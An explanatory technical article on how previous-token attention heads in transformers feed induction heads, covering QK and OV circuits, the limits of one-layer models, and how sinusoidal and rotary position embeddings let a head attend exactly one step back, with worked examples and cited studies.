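# Previous-token heads: how the first layer of an induction circuit attends one position back and records the preceding token

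## What is a previous-token head, and why does an induction circuit need one?

A previous-token head is an attention head, one of the parallel units inside a transformer's attention layers, that puts most of its attention on the position just before the current one and copies information about the token there into the current position. Such a head does little on its own, but in a transformer with two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use the copied information to continue a repeated sequence. After the tokens A B, some other text, and A again, the second-layer head raises the probability of B. This head is called an induction head, and the two heads together are called an induction circuit.

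The account comes from Anthropic, where Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed transformers with zero, one and two layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then formally defined induction heads and followed 34 transformers through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Most of the mechanism is clearest in the 2021 paper's toy models, which are attention-only transformers. Their layers contain attention heads but no feed-forward (MLP) blocks, which make up two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP blocks partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

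### The parts of an attention-only transformer

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of around 50,000. At each position, it gives a probability for every possible next token. The model first uses a lookup table, the token embedding W_E, to turn each token into a vector, which has 768 entries in most of the small models of Elhage and colleagues.

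This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so what one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U converts the vector at each position into logits, one score per vocabulary token, which are then converted into the probabilities.

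Each position has its own residual stream, and *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* emphasizes that attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head multiplies the residual stream x_i at position i by a matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the residual stream x_j at each candidate position j by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. Queries, keys and values are short vectors, typically with 64 entries. The dot product of the query at i with the key at j is the attention score for that pair.

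A mask then removes every position after i, so that the model cannot use the future tokens it has to predict. The softmax function exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. This gives the attention weights A_ij, which are positive and add up to 1. A head with nothing relevant to attend to must therefore still put its weight somewhere, often on the BOS token, a special token at the start of the sequence.

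Finally the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. In one line:

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The score that goes into the softmax also takes a compact form:

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Both formulas leave out layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues rewrote heads this way to separate two jobs. The QK circuit, W_QK, determines which positions a head attends to. The OV circuit, W_OV, determines what the head writes to the current position from whatever it attends to. To show that the separation is real, they suggest a thought experiment in which you run the model once, record all attention weights, and then run it again with the weights frozen at those values. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

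The offset is the distance from the current position back to the attended one, so offset 0 is the current token and offset 1 the previous one. A perfect previous-token head has weight 1 at offset 1 and 0 elsewhere, so its output is h(x)_i = W_OV x_(i−1). If the head is in the first layer, x_(i−1) is just the embedding of the token at i−1, plus a position vector in some models, so the head writes a fixed linear function of the previous token into the current position. Real heads fall short of weight 1, and researchers usually report a previous-token score, the average weight at offset 1 on sequences of random tokens.

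### What the second layer has to match

Take a sequence that opens with BOS at position 0 and continues [A][B][C][D][A]. The model has reached position 5 and should predict [B].

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, prefix matching and copying, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to earlier tokens that came right after a previous copy of the current token. In copying, the head's output raises the logit of whatever token it attends to.

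Copying is the easier property to get. It needs an OV circuit that maps a token's embedding to a higher logit for the same token, and one-layer models already learn many of these. Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model to be copying heads, using a test based on the eigenvalues of the OV circuit.

Prefix matching is the difficult step. The query at position 5 can encode [A] because the residual stream there already contains the embedding of [A]. But if each key encodes only the token at its own position, the query will match position 1, where the earlier [A] is, and copying from there would predict a second [A]. The head needs to attend to position 2 instead. Before any attention layer has run, the residual stream at position 2 contains the embedding of [B] and no information about the token before it.

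So the first layer must supply the missing information there. A previous-token head does this by adding to each position a vector that represents the preceding token. The table shows the sequence afterward.

| Position | Token | Predecessor recorded by the first layer | Match with the query for [A] at position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [A] | BOS | no |
| 2 | [B] | [A] | yes |
| 3 | [C] | [B] | no |
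| 4 | [D] | [C] | no |
| 5 | [A] | [D] | no |

The second-layer head computes its keys from these added vectors, an arrangement called K-composition. Written out, its score for position j is roughly

s_5j ≈ e_Aᵀ W_QK(induction) W_OV(previous-token) e_t(j−1)

where e_A is the embedding of [A] and e_t(j−1) the embedding of the token just before position j. If the product of the two middle matrices gives a high score when the tokens on its left and right are the same, and a low score otherwise, then the softmax puts its weight on position 2. From there the OV circuit of the induction head reads the embedding of [B], which still sits in the same residual stream next to the record of [A], and raises the logit of [B]. Nothing in the procedure depends on which tokens A and B are, and the circuit should therefore work on sequences that never occurred in training.

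Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving their two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads attended to the right places, even though such text looks nothing like the training data. The first-layer head that fed them attended mainly to the previous token and less to the current token and the one two back, so it was only approximately a previous-token head. A software error affected the paper's diagram of which heads compose with each other. A later correction revealed further composition, but the link from the previous-token head to the induction heads remained important.

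The same behaviour appears in larger models. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Li, Benna and colleagues (2024) ran two copies of a random sequence through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The head with the strongest induction pattern was L5H1 (layer 5, head 1, both counted from zero). During the first copy, it attended mostly to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. During the second, it attended mostly to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy. These attention patterns are evidence of how the induction head behaves, but they don't show which earlier head supplied its keys.

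### Why one layer is not enough

A single layer cannot perform induction on its own, because its score s_ij is computed from x_i and x_j as they are before any head has run. The score can depend on the two tokens being compared and their positions, but not on the tokens next to them.

The correct continuation of [A][B][C][D][A] is [B], and that of [C][B][A][D][A] is [D]. Both sequences end in [A] and have [B] at position 2 and [D] at position 4, so a first-layer head gives [B] the same score in both, and likewise [D]. Softmax may scale the two weights up or down together, but their ratio is the same in both sequences. No setting of W_QK can therefore make the head favour [B] in the first sequence and [D] in the second.

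One-layer models use a weaker mechanism, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. A head attends from the current token to an earlier one and raises the probability of a third token coming next. To copy, it attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current token, based on the training data. The tokenizer in their experiments often has a single token for a name with a space in front (" Ralph") but splits the name in two ("R", "alph") when there is no space. Some heads come close to induction by learning to attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works only for names whose spelling is stored in the head's weights, whereas the two-layer circuit handles arbitrary pairs of tokens.

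The fixed ratio constrains one head, but a model with many heads and a clever way of decoding their combined output might still get around it. In the task studied by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), a model must output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. Their paper, *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proves that a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision can do this on all sequences of length n only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to n, even with an alphabet of three symbols.

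The proof uses the transformer to solve a communication problem. Alice holds k bits, Bob holds an index, and Bob must name the bit at that index after a single message from Alice. For Bob to be right on every input, her message needs at least k bits. The proof interleaves their data into one sequence, e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?, in which the f's are Alice's bits and the e's are all 0 except at Bob's index, where he places a "?". The last token is also "?", so the answer to the induction task there is the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer model, the sums inside each head's softmax split into a part that depends only on Alice's tokens and a part that depends only on Bob's. Alice can send her part as a few rounded numbers per head, a constant times hmp bits in all, and Bob can finish the calculation. Her message needs at least k bits, so hmp must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length.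 A previous-token head in an earlier layer would break the split, because the vector at each f would also contain information about the e before it, which Alice does not know.

The bound describes growth and is loose for models of realistic size. A one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has hmp of about 147,000, far more than the 2,048-token context that Elhage and colleagues used, so the theorem does not rule out such a model solving the task. The evidence that one-layer models fail to learn the task in practice is empirical. Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, and Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues (2023) in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task but two-layer models were trainable.

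The two-layer constructions that Sanford and colleagues cite, by contrast, keep the number of heads and the dimension constant, and their precision grows only with the logarithm of n. Bietti's version uses one head per layer.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the idea to any-order Markov chains, sequences in which the next token depends on the last k tokens for a fixed k. Its construction has two heads in the first layer and one in the second, and one of its two variants has no MLP block, only layer normalization on the queries and keys. One first-layer head spreads its attention over offsets 0 to k−1 and the other over offsets 1 to k, with weights that triple at each step back, so the mixture depends on the order of the tokens. When k is 1, the second head attends only to offset 1, which makes it a previous-token head. The weights are chosen by hand, so the result shows what two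 layers can represent but not what training will find.

### A route without a previous-token head

Li and colleagues compare the previous-token design with another way to build an induction head, which uses a duplicate-token head in the first layer. This head attends from the current token to an earlier copy of it and records that copy's position. On [A][B][C][D][A], the head at position 5 finds the [A] at position 1 and copies the position vector for 1 into position 5. The second-layer head builds its query from this vector (Q-composition), and its QK circuit matches "position 1" with the key at position 2. It then copies [B] as before. The shift of one position happens in the second layer, as arithmetic on positions, and the first layer never records any token's predecessor.

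The duplicate-token head must copy a position, so position has to be in the residual stream, where the OV circuit can read it. Whether it is there depends on the model's design. GPT-2 adds a learned position embedding, a vector that marks a token's place in the sequence, to the residual stream before the first layer. Rotary embeddings, a popular newer method, instead rotate the queries and keys and add nothing to the stream. Elhage and colleagues add position vectors only to the inputs of W_Q and W_K in their toy models, and they note that this excludes algorithms that do arithmetic on positions.

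In models built like GPT-2 both routes are open, and Li and colleagues say that earlier work on two-layer attention-only transformers had discovered both. They concentrate on Q-composition because it resembles a model of human memory, so their focus isn't evidence of how often training produces it. Finding an induction head in such a model therefore doesn't show that a previous-token head feeds it, and someone has to check the first layer. A previous-token head needs position only in its queries and keys, to choose where to attend, and its OV circuit has to carry only token information, so it can form under any of these position schemes.

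## How can position embeddings point a head exactly one step back?

A first-layer head that receives only token embeddings cannot single out the previous token. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove this with a sequence of three tokens, BOS followed by the same token twice. A previous-token head at the last position should put nearly all its weight on the middle position. But the middle and last positions hold the same token, so they have the same key and get the same weight. BOS also gets some weight, which leaves the middle position with less than half. After ten copies of a token, the previous one gets less than a tenth.

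The proof covers a single head acting alone. In later layers, the mask itself provides some information about position, because each position can attend to a different number of tokens. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a transformer can in principle recover position this way, but they see its reliance on the universal approximation theorem as a practical limitation. A first-layer head has no earlier layer to recover position for it, so the model has to supply the position another way.

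### One position vector against the rest

Position embeddings can do this even in a very small model. In *Sparse attention 4*, Liu (2026) trained a model with one attention layer and no MLP blocks to output the second-to-last of four tokens, so that [A][B][C][D] gives [C]. The vocabulary had 30 tokens, and each embedding had two entries. The model learned the task reasonably well with position embeddings but could not learn it without them.

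Call the position vectors p_0, p_−1, p_−2 and p_−3, counting back from the last token. During training, p_−1 moved in the opposite direction from the other three. Along the direction s = (1, 1), p_−1 had a negative projection and the others had positive ones. The learned matrix that plays the role of W_QK, with its rows separated by a semicolon, was

[−0.41, 1.35; 0.19, −2.25]

Multiplying it by s on both sides gives −0.41 + 1.35 + 0.19 − 2.25 ≈ −1.1. The score is therefore negative for two position vectors on the same side along s and positive for two on opposite sides. The query comes from p_0, and only p_−1 is on the opposite side.

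If the vectors were exactly s for the last token, −s for the previous token and s for the other two, the previous token would score +1.1 and every other token −1.1. The previous token would then get a weight of about 0.76. Doubling the length of all the vectors would quadruple the scores and raise that weight above 0.999.

Liu found that the model solved the task only approximately. Its results got worse with a larger vocabulary or a longer context and improved with more embedding dimensions. Liu interprets this as inefficiency, since a one-dimensional position vector should be enough if the scores are computed suitably.

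The task is also easier than what a real previous-token head does, because the query always comes from the fourth position, so each position vector can keep one fixed role. In running text, position 7 is one back from a query at position 8 but two back from a query at position 9, and a single W_QK has to work for both queries.

### A shift is a rotation

Elhage and colleagues explain in a short note how one matrix can point a head exactly one step back. Their one-layer models had a few heads that strongly preferred certain relative positions, including one that attended to either the current or the previous token. The note assumes that the position embeddings are sinusoidal, whether fixed by design or learned.

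Take two entries of such an embedding:

p_t = (cos ωt, sin ωt)

This is a point on a circle of radius 1 that advances by an angle ω, the frequency, with every token. The matrix that rotates the plane by ω is

R(ω) = [cos ω, −sin ω; sin ω, cos ω]

and the angle-addition formulas give R(ω) p_s = p_(s+1). The first entry, for example, is cos ω cos ωs − sin ω sin ωs, which equals cos ω(s+1). Since R(ω) does not depend on s, the same matrix takes position 3 to 4 and position 300 to 301.

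Now set W_QK = βR(ω), where β is a positive number that sets the scale. The score between a query at position t and a key at position s is

p_tᵀ βR(ω) p_s = β p_t · p_(s+1) = β cos(ω(t − s − 1))

The last step holds because the dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is largest when its argument is 0, which happens at s = t − 1 for every t. In terms of the offset d = t − s, the score is β cos(ω(d − 1)). Rotating by 2ω instead would make the head attend two tokens back.

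The head can form this product in more than one way. W_K can turn each key forward one step while W_Q leaves the queries alone, or W_Q can turn each query back one step while W_K leaves the keys alone. Both give the same scores because the scores depend only on the product.

The cosine is symmetric around offset 1, so offsets 0 and 2 always get equal scores. This fits the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, whose imperfect previous-token head also gave some attention to both offsets. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, an analysis of L0H3 in a public two-layer model, found nearly equal scores at those offsets when the model received only position vectors.

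### How sharp the peak can be

The pre-softmax score at offset 1 is higher than the scores at offsets 0 and 2 by β(1 − cos ω). A gap of 4.6 is a convenient target because it gives the previous token about 100 times the attention weight of either neighbour (e^4.6 ≈ 100).

A slow frequency requires a large β. At ω = 0.1, neighbouring positions are almost the same point on the circle, so 1 − cos ω is only about 0.005 and β has to be about 920. For small ω the lead is close to βω²/2, so halving the frequency quadruples the β that the head needs.

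A fast frequency needs only a small β, but it can't distinguish some offsets. At ω = π/2, neighbouring positions are at right angles, so β = 4.6 is enough to separate them. But four steps make a full turn, so offsets 1, 5 and 9 all get the same score. The slow frequency has the same problem at longer distances. At ω = 0.1 a full turn takes about 63 tokens, and even with β = 920, offset 64 scores only 0.13 below offset 1. A context of 2,048 tokens contains more than thirty such turns.

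A head can get around the trade-off by using several frequencies at once. A position embedding with hundreds of entries holds many pairs, each turning at its own speed, and W_QK can rotate each pair by its own angle. The scores then add up:

score(d) = Σ_k β_k cos(ω_k(d − 1))

Every cosine equals 1 at offset 1. At any other offset, their sum is lower unless every cosine has completed a whole number of full turns.

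Suppose the head uses π/2 and π/8, both with β = 4.6, and the query is at position 9, so it can attend to offsets 0 to 9. The table gives the full softmax row next to the row for π/2 alone.

| Offset | Score, π/2 alone | Weight, π/2 alone | Score, π/2 and π/8 | Weight, π/2 and π/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 4.25 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 0.328 | 9.20 | 0.976 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.003 | 4.25 | 0.007 |
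| 3 | −4.60 | below 0.001 | −1.35 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.003 | 1.76 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 4.60 | 0.328 | 4.60 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.003 | −1.76 | below 0.001 |
| 7 | −4.60 | below 0.001 | −7.85 | below 0.001 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.003 | −4.25 | below 0.001 |
| 9 | 4.60 | 0.328 | 0 | below 0.001 |

With the frequency π/2 alone, the head splits its attention among three offsets. Adding the frequency π/8 puts 97.6 percent of the attention on offset 1, and the next highest, offset 5, gets 1 percent.

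These two frequencies repeat together after 16 tokens, but the head can use more pairs, each with a period four times longer than the last. Six pairs, with periods of 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, are enough for a context of 2,048. When a wrong offset is k steps from offset 1, the fastest cosine is 0 or −1 unless k is a multiple of 4. If k is a multiple of 4 but not of 16, the next cosine is 0 or −1, and so on for the longer periods. Every wrong offset therefore scores at least β lower than offset 1. The six pairs take up 12 dimensions, and a 64-dimensional head has room for 32 pairs.

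Real position embeddings are less tidy than this. The sinusoidal scheme in the original transformer uses frequencies from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000, and learned embeddings only approximate a set of circles. According to *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, the learned vectors in a small model from the TransformerLens library form a helix, as those of GPT-2 do. The dot product between two nearby positions falls with distance and then oscillates, as a sum of cosines would.

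The ends of the context are exceptions. The vector for position 0 has small negative dot products with its neighbours, the vector for the last position, 1,023, is near the origin of the plot, and the vectors for early positions are longer than the rest. The rotation argument assumes that all the vectors have equal length and lie on the same circles, so it should describe such a model better in the middle of its context than at the ends.

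### Where the position vectors enter the model

Whether a model adds its position vectors to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, or only to the inputs of W_Q and W_K, as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues do, its first-layer heads apply W_Q and W_K to the sum of a token embedding e and a position vector p. The score therefore has four terms:

s_ts = p_tᵀ W_QK p_s + p_tᵀ W_QK e_s + e_tᵀ W_QK p_s + e_tᵀ W_QK e_s

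The p–p term contains the rotation. The p–e term gives a bonus to particular tokens wherever they appear, the e–p term makes the head's preferred positions depend on the current token, and the e–e term matches tokens with tokens. In a clean previous-token head, the three terms that involve tokens must be small or about the same for every key, because adding a constant to all the scores does not change the softmax.

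The margin for error is modest. In the row for π/2 and π/8 above, if the token two back gets a bonus of 3 from the p–e term, its weight rises from 0.007 to 0.12 and the previous token's weight falls from 0.98 to 0.86.

*positional kernels of attention heads* uses this additive structure to analyze a head. It splits the head's key at each position into a fixed positional part and a part that depends on content. The aim is to describe what the head does at one position, then use the positional part to extend that description to the other positions.

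A model can limit the interference by storing positions and tokens in different directions. In GPT-2, most of the content of the position vectors lies in about thirty directions that the token embeddings barely use. W_Q and W_K can then read those directions and largely ignore the rest.

The two designs differ in what the OV circuit writes. When position is in the residual stream, an ideal previous-token head writes W_OV(e_(t−1) + p_(t−1)), which includes the preceding token's position as well as its identity unless W_V filters the position out. When position goes only to the queries and keys, the head writes only W_OV e_(t−1). This makes the shifted token information easier to isolate, but the attention scores still contain token terms.

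Several public two-layer models follow the second design. One, with 768 dimensions and 12 heads per layer, comes with a course on interpretability, and another has 256 dimensions and 8 heads per layer. Their position vectors are learned, and their configuration files list the option as "shortformer", after the paper that proposed it. The post on the TransformerLens embeddings doesn't specify whether that model also adds its position vectors to the residual stream, so we can't tell from the helix alone whether its previous-token head can copy positions.

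### Rotary embeddings

In the rotary scheme, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2021, the model divides the entries of the query and key at position t into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to t. If R_t is the matrix that performs all these rotations at once, the score is

(R_t q_t)ᵀ (R_s k_s) = q_tᵀ R_(s−t) k_s

because, as *AdaRoPE* (2026) puts the key property, R_tᵀ R_s = R_(s−t). Only the difference between the positions survives. Writing τ for s − t, which is the offset with a minus sign, and substituting q_t = W_Q x_t and k_s = W_K x_s gives

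s_ts = x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K x_s

The QK circuit is now a family of matrices W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K, one for each offset, where the additive designs have a single W_QK.

The pairs rotate at different speeds. *LeRoPE* (2026) gives the standard frequencies as θ_m = b^(−2m/d), where d is the dimension of the head, m runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and the base b is typically 10,000. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian.

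Barbero and colleagues construct a previous-token head from this as follows. Every query is the same vector ψ, whatever the token, and every key is ψ turned forward by one step. For a single pair with frequency g, the score at offset d is then

‖ψ‖² cos(g(d − 1))

This is the formula from the sinusoidal case, with ‖ψ‖² in place of β. Making ψ longer sharpens the peak, and Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any fixed sequence length, the weight at offset 1 can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

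The construction needs queries and keys that hardly vary from token to token. In the first layer of a rotary model, the residual stream contains only token embeddings, so W_Q and W_K must either pick out a component that all the embeddings share or rely on a bias term to add a constant vector. In a sinusoidal model, the position vectors supply the part of the queries and keys that doesn't depend on the token.

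Barbero and colleagues show that, with rotary embeddings, for any query and any distance, some key makes the attention score peak at exactly that distance. For random Gaussian queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. The argument that rotary embeddings favour nearby tokens by design, which goes back to Su and colleagues, holds only when the query and key already point the same way. *LLM Biases* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion by writing the score as a sum of cosines, one per pair of dimensions, each with its own amplitude and phase. The position that a head favours depends on these amplitudes and phases as well as on distance. In a previous-token head, the phases cancel the rotation at offset 1.

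The proof guarantees a solution, though with a single pair it can require a very large ‖ψ‖². At 1 radian per token, a lead of 4.6 over the neighbouring offsets requires ‖ψ‖² of about 10. But 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns, so offset 45 is nearly tied with offset 1, and a lead of 4.6 over offset 45 would require ‖ψ‖² of about 29,000.

Again, using several frequencies together requires much less strength from each pair. In a head with 128 pairs and a base of 10,000, the four fastest turn by 1, 0.93, 0.87 and 0.81 radians per token. If each contributes with a strength of 3, offset 1 leads its neighbours by about 4.6. Offset 7 almost ties with offset 1 on the fastest pair alone, because 6 radians is close to a full turn, but with all four pairs it trails by about 5.1.

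### Which rotary frequencies serve offset 1

Barbero and colleagues looked for this pattern in Gemma 7B, an open Google model with 128 pairs in each head. For each pair, they measured the lengths of the two-entry pieces of the queries and keys, averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations. The product of the two lengths is an upper limit on what the pair can add to a score, so a pair with short pieces can add little.

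Across the model, most of the length was in the slow frequencies. Two of the sixteen heads in the first layer stood out for using the fastest frequencies, especially in the keys. Head 8 was a previous-token head, and head 5 attended to the current token. The authors report that the learned queries and keys closely resemble their construction, and that looking for high-frequency use consistently identified heads with purely positional patterns. In one such head, in the last layer, no piece was longer than 10, so the weights did not need extreme values to produce a sharp pattern. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B showed similar patterns despite having different design choices.

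The labour is divided this way because the lead, 1 − cos ω, is small for slow pairs. A slow pair barely distinguishes offset 1 from offset 2, so it is of little use for finding the previous token but good for comparing tokens at any distance.

Another head in Gemma 7B uses both fast and slow frequencies. It attends to the preceding token if that token is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise. Barbero and colleagues link its fast frequencies to the check on the previous position, and believe that a band of slow ones keeps its attention on BOS. A head can therefore check the previous position but attend to it only for certain tokens, which makes it a poor previous-token head on random text.

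The lengths are indirect evidence, and Barbero and colleagues caution that the middle frequencies are weak but not zero, and could still play a role. Their training experiments also complicate the interpretation. The researchers trained versions of the smaller Gemma 2B from scratch with different sets of frequencies and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better.

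| Frequencies in use | Perplexity on Wiki | Perplexity on FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| Slowest quarter removed | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest quarter removed | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| None (no position encoding) | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

Removing the fastest quarter of the frequencies made almost no difference to perplexity on Wiki and a small difference on FlanV2. With a base of 10,000, the fastest frequency left is about 0.1 radians per token, which needed β near 920 when used alone. Either these models still formed previous-token heads by using many slower pairs with large weights, or they managed without sharp previous-token heads. We can't tell which from perplexity. Gemma 7B uses the fast frequencies for offset 1, but it is not clear that a model needs them.

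Newer designs relax the assumption that every head must rotate its pairs of entries on the same schedule. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads in which some dimensions do not rotate and match tokens regardless of position, while the rotating dimensions select offset 1. *LeRoPE* makes the frequencies learnable, and *AdaRoPE* argues for different rotations in different heads, so a previous-token head could in principle have its own fast frequencies. If all of a head's frequencies are zero, R_τ is the identity matrix, so the head has no position information and the proof with the repeated token applies again.

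## How do trained heads actually single out the previous token?

A rotation of the position vectors can make a head attend exactly one position back, but training doesn't have to produce that rotation. The trained heads that researchers have analyzed use at least two mechanisms. One is close to the rotation, and the other works indirectly, by giving recent tokens high scores and then ruling out the current one.

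### The previous-token score

Researchers find these heads by averaging attention weights. For a sequence of n tokens, with positions counted from 0, the previous-token score of a head is

score = (1/(n−1)) Σ_i A_(i,i−1), with i running from 1 to n−1

averaged again over many sequences. A perfect previous-token head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see scores about 0.07 on sequences of 50 tokens, so a score of 0.1 means very little.

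*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies one circuit in GPT-2 small, uses this average and finds that L4H11 and L2H2 score highest on random tokens. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) instead reads the weight only at the last token of each sequence, over 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens. The head detector in TransformerLens compares a head's whole attention pattern with an ideal matrix that has ones just below the main diagonal, and can optionally exclude BOS and the current token.

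How a previous-token score treats attention to BOS can change the result a lot. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to BOS, 0.4 to the previous token and 0.1 to everything else. Its plain average score is 0.4, but the previous token gets 0.8 of the attention that doesn't go to BOS. Whether this counts as a good previous-token head depends on whether attention to BOS is a failure or just a way of doing nothing. Two scores are comparable only if they treat BOS the same way.

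Testing on random tokens matters because in ordinary text the previous token is often the one a content-based head would choose anyway. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe such a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and 1776 into "1" and "776". In both cases the head attends from the second piece to the first. The offset is 1, but the head attends there because the two pieces belong together. In a fixed prompt, it attended strongly to the first piece only for the years 1000 to 1986. Attention of this kind raises the average at offset 1 on ordinary text but mostly disappears on random tokens.

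Random tokens also isolate the part of the score that comes from position. When every token is drawn independently, the token two back has the same distribution as the token ten back, so the terms that involve tokens add the same amount on average at each of those offsets, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output. The exceptions are BOS, which is always the same token, and offset 0, where the key and query come from the same token, so a head's tendency to favour or avoid copies of the current token still affects the score there.

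Olsson and colleagues give a related reason for testing induction heads on repeated random sequences. On real text, a simple copying head can attend to earlier tokens that would plausibly come next, and so look like an induction head without doing induction.

A random-token score can, however, miss behaviour that depends on the text. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what one would infer from a narrow task, and a string of random tokens is a narrow task. A head that looks clean on average can also vary from token to token. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* identifies the previous-token head of another small model by eye, from its attention on a short piece of web text. This head, L0H0, mostly attends to the previous token, but from " to" it sometimes attends to the current token, and from " Barcelona" it gives a substantial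 share of its attention to the start token.

### A head that works from position alone

The most direct test of the rotation account is to give a head its position vectors and token embeddings separately. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* does this for L0H3, a previous-token head in the public two-layer attention-only model from TransformerLens. It runs the model on random tokens with position vectors only, with token embeddings only, and with both, then compares the attention scores from position 8.

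With position vectors only, position 7 scores highest. Positions 6 and 8 come next with nearly equal scores, and all other positions score much lower. This matches the shape of β cos(ω(d − 1)), which peaks at offset 1 and has equal values at offsets 0 and 2. After the softmax, nearly all the attention is on position 7.

With token embeddings only, the scores are roughly constant across all positions except BOS, which scores higher and gets practically all the attention after the softmax. If L0H3 avoided copies of the current token, the scores would dip at position 8, where the current token is. They don't, so L0H3 gets its preference for offset 1 from position alone.

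With both token and position inputs, the head attends mainly to BOS and position 7, the previous token. Positions 6 and 8 get about 0.07 each, which leaves at most about 0.86 for BOS and the previous token together. The token input shifts attention toward BOS and also flattens the peak that the position input creates.

A replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, which Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, suggests that the leftover attention matters little. Scherlis worked with two-layer attention-only transformers that usually had one previous-token head in the first layer. He measured how much the loss rose when he removed the head. Replacing the head's attention with exact previous-token attention, which leaves nothing for other tokens, recovered 99 percent of that difference. These were different models from the one with L0H3, and I would not assume the same figure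 for a head that gives more weight to BOS, but 0.07 on each neighbour need not do much harm.

### The exception at position 0

With position vectors only, L0H3 doesn't attend from position 1 back to position 0. The pattern looks normal when token embeddings are included, probably because position 0 normally holds BOS, whose embedding attracts attention by itself.

The failure shows up in the model's predictions when an ordinary token replaces BOS. Normally, if [A][B] appears at positions 1 and 2 and [A] appears again later, the model gives [B] an average probability of 0.055. If the sequence starts with [A] at position 0 instead of BOS, the probability of [B] is 7.2×10⁻⁶, about 7,600 times lower and below the 2×10⁻⁵ of a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens. The induction head's attention changes accordingly.

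Several causes could produce this:

- L0H3 may not attend from [B] to [A], so that position 1 never receives a record of [A].
- L0H3 may attend correctly, but its value vector for position 0 may carry something other than the usual token information.
- The queries or keys of the induction head may not work properly without BOS, even if the record is there.

The analysis doesn't separate these possibilities, and the comparison both moves [A] to position 0 and removes BOS. Checking L0H3's attention from position 1 in the failing sequence would settle the first possibility. The underlying reason is probably training. If every training sequence starts with BOS, the model never has to record an ordinary token at position 0.

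A previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it can both look broken if the test sequence lacks a start token. Olsson and colleagues note that they left this token out of their copying test by mistake, and that without it some heads that match prefixes on real text would get abnormally low scores.

### Nearly constant queries and keys

A model with rotary embeddings has no separate position vectors to feed in, so researchers have to look for the mechanism in the weights. The construction by Barbero and colleagues requires a query and a key that hardly vary from token to token, with the key rotated one step forward. There is some evidence for this construction in a trained model.

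*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction, and trains them so that only a few matter for any given input. The model's clearest previous-token head, L1H1 in the second layer, puts around 60 percent of its attention on the previous token.

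Most pieces in that layer matter on only a fraction of tokens, but the largest query piece matters on 96.7 percent and the largest key piece on 99.8 percent, so both are active almost regardless of the text. Their contribution to the attention score is strongest at small offsets and weak or negative further back. Removing the largest query piece sharply reduces attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece has no visible effect on average attention.

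So the model has a nearly constant query and a nearly constant key whose match depends on distance, as the construction requires. But the pair favours recent tokens in general, whereas the construction peaks sharply at offset 1. L1H1 is also not in the first layer, so it could in principle use position information from earlier heads.

The same query piece helps explain the other 40 percent. It also interacts with a key piece that matters on only 16 percent of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines. This interaction is strongest at longer offsets. One head can therefore attend to the previous token by default and to a recent syntax boundary when there is one.

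### GPT-2's position vectors form a helix

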